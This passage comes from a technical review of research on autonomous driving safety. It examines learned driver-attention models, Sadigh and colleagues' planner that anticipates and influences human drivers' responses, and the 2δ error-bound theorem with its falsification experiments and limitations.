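Their own system is designed to keep the driver's response time short. Eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch record her gaze, heart rate and sweating. A neural network uses these data and data about the car to predict whether she would respond to a request, how quickly, and how well she would then drive, with accuracies of 96%, 93% and 83% respectively. A controller then chooses warnings and a speed to suit her state. They use a Markov chain to compare possible controllers by risk, annoyance to the driver and progress of the journey. Even with three levels of attention, two warnings and two speeds, there are about 10¹⁴ possible controllers, so they search with a genetic algorithm instead of checking every one.

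Calinescu and colleagues accept those error rates because the car can still stop safely when a prediction is wrong. Li and colleagues' design could not tolerate them, because it relies on the driver taking over within T steps every time. Calinescu and colleagues' newer system is also unfinished. Its results depend on how quickly drivers gain and lose attention under each combination of warnings and speed, and the researchers describe these rates as much harder to determine than the controller's timing.

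### Learning the driver's part

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, put a learned model of the driver into the synthesis game. Instead of using T, they include the driver's reaction time in this model. Their problem is the reverse of a handover, because the person drives and the automation steps in.

They begin with a simulated driver based on ACT-R, the theory of cognition that Eiras and colleagues also used. The driver follows another car on a single-lane road and chooses its acceleration from the time gap between them. A learning algorithm gives the driver sequences of gaps, each gap being one of four sizes, and records its responses. From these it builds a model, in which sequences that lead to the same later behaviour share a state. The algorithm then tries random sequences and corrects the model wherever its prediction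 differs from the driver's response. The final model has 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and gap size.

A synthesis tool combines this model with models of the two cars and of sensor errors, and computes when the automation should act. The automation prompts the driver to look at the gap again when the risk is low, and overrides her and brakes when it is high. This strategy provably keeps the following car behind the leader if the driver behaves like the learned model.

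That model describes a computer program, and nobody has yet tested the strategy with human drivers. Hajnorouzi and colleagues added the timing by hand and had not yet applied their planned method for refining the model after failures. When there is no hazard, the car should apply whatever acceleration the driver chooses, but the two values differ, without explanation, in two of the three no-hazard rows of the published simulation extract.

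The approach could still improve on a fixed T. A learned model of a handover would need separate states for a driver who is looking away, one who has noticed the alert, and one who has her hands on the wheel but doesn't yet understand the traffic. The advisory controller could then time each alert to the driver's state, and warn a texting driver earlier than one who is already watching the road. Researchers would need recordings of many real handovers, including ones that went badly, to build such a model.

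## How wrong a car's model of other drivers can be, 2016 to 2019

A car can alert its own driver, but it can't alert the driver in the next lane in the same way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry, Dragan and colleagues argued that a car which only keeps out of other drivers' way is defensive and hard for them to understand. Their interaction-aware planner uses other drivers' reactions to the car, so its safety depends on predicting those reactions correctly.

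### Planning around a driver's response

In principle, the car and the driver are playing a game in which each tries to influence the other without knowing the other's aims. Sadigh's dissertation gives two reasons for not solving that game. The computation is out of reach, and people don't reason that way in everyday driving. The planner uses a simpler version in which the car moves first. The driver knows what the car will do over the next few moments and chooses whatever suits her best. The car then plans as follows:

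1. It takes a candidate plan, a sequence of steering and acceleration inputs for the next N time steps.
2. It computes the driver's best response, the sequence of inputs that scores highest on her learned reward function if the car follows that plan.
3. It scores the plan on its own reward function, assuming that she responds in this way.
4. It adjusts the plan to raise the score, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds no further improvement.
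5. It carries out only the first time step of the plan, observes the result and starts again.

Step 4 is the hard one because every change to the car's plan also changes the driver's response. At her best response, the slope of her reward function is zero, and it has to stay zero as the plan changes. Differentiating that condition shows how her response shifts with the plan, and therefore which way to adjust the plan. This lets the planner run in close to real time.

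The driver's reward function scores driving as a weighted sum of five features that the researchers chose: distance from the road's edges, distance from the lane centre, speed, heading and distance from other vehicles. The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. The method assumes that the probability of a driver choosing a sequence of actions is proportional to e raised to the sequence's score, so higher-scoring sequences are more likely. It then finds the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. The recordings came from one person, driving in a simulator among automated cars on preset routes.

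The learned driver is therefore noisy and sometimes chooses a second-best action. The planner drops the noise and expects the best response every time.

### What ten drivers did

In the user study, ten participants, each with a licence and at least two years' driving experience, drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward function covered ordinary aims such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the experimental condition, Sadigh and her co-authors added a term for having a particular effect on the participant.

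| Added aim | What the car did | Participants' behaviour compared with the control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Merged in front of her | Lower squared speed (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001) |
| Move the driver left or right | Blocked two lanes | Further left (p < 0.0001) or further right (p < 0.001), as intended |
| Let the driver cross an intersection first | Backed up slightly | Crossed first more often (χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001) |

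These effects are far too large to be chance, although all the observations come from ten people. The car backed up at the intersection because its model predicted that the other driver would then go first. Nobody programmed this or the other manoeuvres by hand. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) also found that the planner was more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle.

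However, the study tested whether people reacted in the intended direction, which is easier than predicting exactly what they will do. Participants slowed down when the car merged, but their behavior didn't match that of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly. That difference matters when a car is merging into a gap that will exist only if the other driver slows down enough. Sadigh's later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the planner as influencing people "toward safer outcomes", but the study measured speed, position and who crossed first.

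### Finding out what kind of driver it is

One person's driving can't represent everyone's, so in a second project from 2016 the car keeps a probability for each of several kinds of driver and updates these probabilities as it watches the other driver. It can also test the driver, for example by edging into her lane. The experiments used two kinds of driver, attentive and distracted. The researchers made the distracted model by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions in the learned reward function.

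Eight people took part, and played a game on a phone when they were supposed to be distracted. On average, the car gave a probability of 0.66 that a driver was attentive when she was attentive, and 0.34 when she was distracted. Testing drivers gave more accurate results than only watching them. But Sadigh reports that the car's reward function, which traded safety against progress, was inadequate in these experiments. The car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle or hit it.

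This approach reduces the error in the driver model only if the real driver resembles one of the kinds on the list.

### Why the margin is 2δ

In 2019 Sadigh and colleagues considered every driver whose true reward function is close to the learned one. The two are close if their scores differ by less than δ for every starting position, every plan of the car and every response by the driver.

The researchers keep the car's plan fixed and look for the response that is worst for the car, among those that would be best for some driver within the bound. Searching through all possible reward functions would be hopeless. Their Theorem 1 replaces that search with a simple test. A driver within the bound may choose a response u exactly when

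R(u) > R* − 2δ,

where R(u) is the learned score of u and R* is the learned score of the response the car predicts.

To see why, suppose the driver chooses u instead of the predicted response. Her true score for u is then at least as high as her true score for the prediction. The learned score of u is less than δ below its true score, and the true score of the prediction is less than δ below R*, so the learned score of u is less than 2δ below R*. The bound is 2δ because the learned score can be too low for u and too high for the prediction, each by less than δ.

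The converse also holds. Take any response that passes the test, add almost δ to its learned score and subtract the same amount from every other score. That response now comes out on top, so a driver with those scores would choose it. (The published proof shifts the scores by exactly δ, which its own strict bound rules out, but a slightly smaller shift works.)

Suppose, with invented scores, that the learned reward is 1.00 for yielding to the car, 0.95 for holding speed and 0.80 for accelerating into a collision, so the car expects the driver to yield. If δ is 0.05, she may choose any action with a learned score above 0.90, so she might hold her speed but won't cause a collision. If δ is 0.11, the cut-off falls to 0.78, and she might accelerate into the collision. Her true scores might then be 0.905 for accelerating, 0.895 for yielding and 0.845 for holding speed. In this example, a collision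 becomes possible once δ exceeds 0.10, which is half the gap between the learned scores for yielding and accelerating.

The theorem assumes very little about the driver. Her true reward function can have any form, and any behaviour, even panic, is the best choice under some reward function. A driver who behaves very differently from the model requires a larger δ, so the theorem covers her only if the chosen δ is large enough.

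### Estimating δ from comparisons

Nobody can observe a driver's true reward function, so Sadigh and colleagues estimate the error in the learned one by asking the driver which of two trajectories, A or B, she prefers. If she prefers A, its true score is higher. Each true score is the learned score plus an error, so preferring A means that the error for A minus the error for B is greater than the learned score of B minus the learned score of A. The car can calculate the difference in learned scores, which serves as a threshold. Each answer shows whether the difference in errors is above (+) or below (−) that threshold.

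Suppose five questions have thresholds of −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the answers, in that order, are +, +, −, + and −. For each threshold, the method estimates the probability that the difference in errors lies below it. On its own, a + would give an estimate of 0 and a − an estimate of 1. But the probability can't fall as the threshold rises, and the third and fourth answers would make it fall from 1 to 0. The method therefore pools those two answers and assigns both thresholds the share of minuses in the pool, which is one half. The estimates are then 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Sorting the answers is the slowest part of the calculation, so the method can handle a very large number of them.

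The researchers then choose δ so that the errors of two trajectories differ by more than 2δ with a probability below ε, the error they are willing to tolerate. They can use this difference directly because the theorem needs a limit only on it. In the example, the estimated difference always lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so setting δ to 0.15 would appear to cover every case, even though the estimate rests on only five answers. The 2014 driver model had the same weakness with events missing from its data.

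### Two simulated collisions

Sadigh and colleagues tried the search on two simulated manoeuvres. In the first, the automated car changes lanes in front of a human driver. If she follows the learned reward function, the cars pass safely. They come closer together at δ = 0.025, and the search finds a collision once δ reaches 0.11. In the second, the automated car crosses an intersection, and the search finds a collision at only δ = 0.025. Each search took 0.25 seconds on average.

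They also say that collision avoidance fails for any driver whose reward function is at least 0.11 away from the learned one. The theorem doesn't support this, because it shows only that some driver within the bound could cause a collision. Another driver equally far from the model might differ by being more careful.

To find a realistic δ, they asked a human subject to make 100 comparisons and settled on 0.1. With that value, the lane change passes narrowly and the intersection fails. They report a "confidence level of ε = 0.74", although they had defined ε as the tolerated error and 1 − ε as the confidence level. By that definition, the error could exceed the bound in up to 74% of comparisons. They probably meant that the error stays within the bound in 74% of comparisons, which would still leave about a quarter outside it.

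The lane change passes with δ at 0.10, which covers 74% of comparisons. The authors suggest that a normal distribution may fit the errors well. If it does, and is centred on zero, covering a more usual 95% of comparisons raises δ to about 0.17, and the lane change then fails too.

### Whether this is verification

The 2019 paper uses falsification, although its title refers to verification. Falsification searches for cases in which the car behaves unsafely, and finding none proves safety only if the search covers every case. Kress-Gazit and colleagues, including Sadigh, consider it unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system. Sadigh also writes in her dissertation that falsification is "not enough" for designing safe controllers.

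The search doesn't cover every case. Its solver improves a candidate step by step and can stop at an outcome that is worse than those near it but not the worst overall. The intersection results show signs of this. As δ grows, the driver has more possible responses, so the car's worst-case reward can only stay the same or fall, yet in the published graph it sometimes rises. The authors suspect that the solver got stuck, and they must be right, because a complete search could never produce such a rise. The thresholds of 0.11 and 0.025 are therefore upper limits, and a better search might find collisions at smaller values of δ.

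The search also holds the car's plan fixed, whereas the real car replans at every step. If the driver starts to accelerate, the car may have time to brake, so some of the collisions found would not happen. But replanning could also cause collisions that the search misses. At each step the car predicts that she will yield, and a series of small errors could bring it to a position from which it can't escape. The authors point out that their method works with any way of choosing the car's actions over a limited period, but this doesn't answer the objection. The dissertation leaves open how to use the search's results while the car is driving.

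The theorem requires an error bound that holds for every trajectory, but the comparisons show only how large the errors usually are. Sadigh and colleagues therefore claim only "statistical verification guarantees" for the learned reward function. Because the car picks the plan with the best predicted outcome, the errors it meets aren't a typical sample. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which is about learned models in general, describes how this kind of selection amplifies a model's errors. Suppose a car compares 20 plans, and each has an independent 5% chance that the model is dangerously optimistic about the driver's response. The chance that at least one plan has this fault is 64%, and the fault makes the car more likely to choose that plan.

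People's answers may also differ from how they drive. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 people drove in a simulator and later rode in simulated automated cars with different styles, one of them secretly their own. Participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. On each task, between 46% and 67% failed to recognise their own driving. A δ based on stated preferences might therefore describe a more careful driver than the real one. Sadigh and her co-authors cite this study and acknowledge the difference, but consider preferences a reasonable estimate for falsification.

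That reply seems too optimistic about collisions. In the theorem, a driver crashes because crashing gives her the highest reward, even though she knows the car's plan. Almost anyone who saw the two trajectories on a screen would prefer yielding to crashing, and that answer would rule out the reward function behind the simulated collision. Real drivers crash because they misjudge a gap or fail to look, and comparisons on a screen don't reveal such mistakes. The dissertation similarly says that a rational reward function can't explain people's behavior in many extreme events, such as car accidents. A better estimate of δ would need recordings of people driving under pressure, including near misses.

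Even a correct reward function leaves out the noise in a driver's choices. If a driver followed the learning method's formula exactly, the invented scores of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.80 would give probabilities of 36%, 34% and 30%, so she would cause a collision almost a third of the time. Real scores may be further apart, but the lane change fails when 2δ is 0.22, and on the formula's scale a response that scores 0.22 below the best is still 80% as likely as the best one. The simulations may use a different scale, in which case a δ of 0.11 is hard to interpret without knowing that scale.

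### Planning with learned models since then

Newer planners can avoid assuming that drivers maximise a reward. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) trains a driving planner inside a learned model that predicts how surrounding traffic will move after each of the car's actions. It describes realistic simulation of these reactions as a key challenge. The theorem doesn't apply directly to such a model, because δ is defined using a learned reward function and the model has none. An engineer would instead need a limit on the error in the predicted movements that holds for the plans the car actually chooses.

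A model that estimates its own uncertainty could help, but only if the planner uses the estimate. *Towards Safe World Models* places the fault with the planner if it treats a forecast as certain after the model has marked it as unreliable. The 2016 planner has a similar fault, because it learns a model of a noisy driver and then plans as if the driver always makes the best response.
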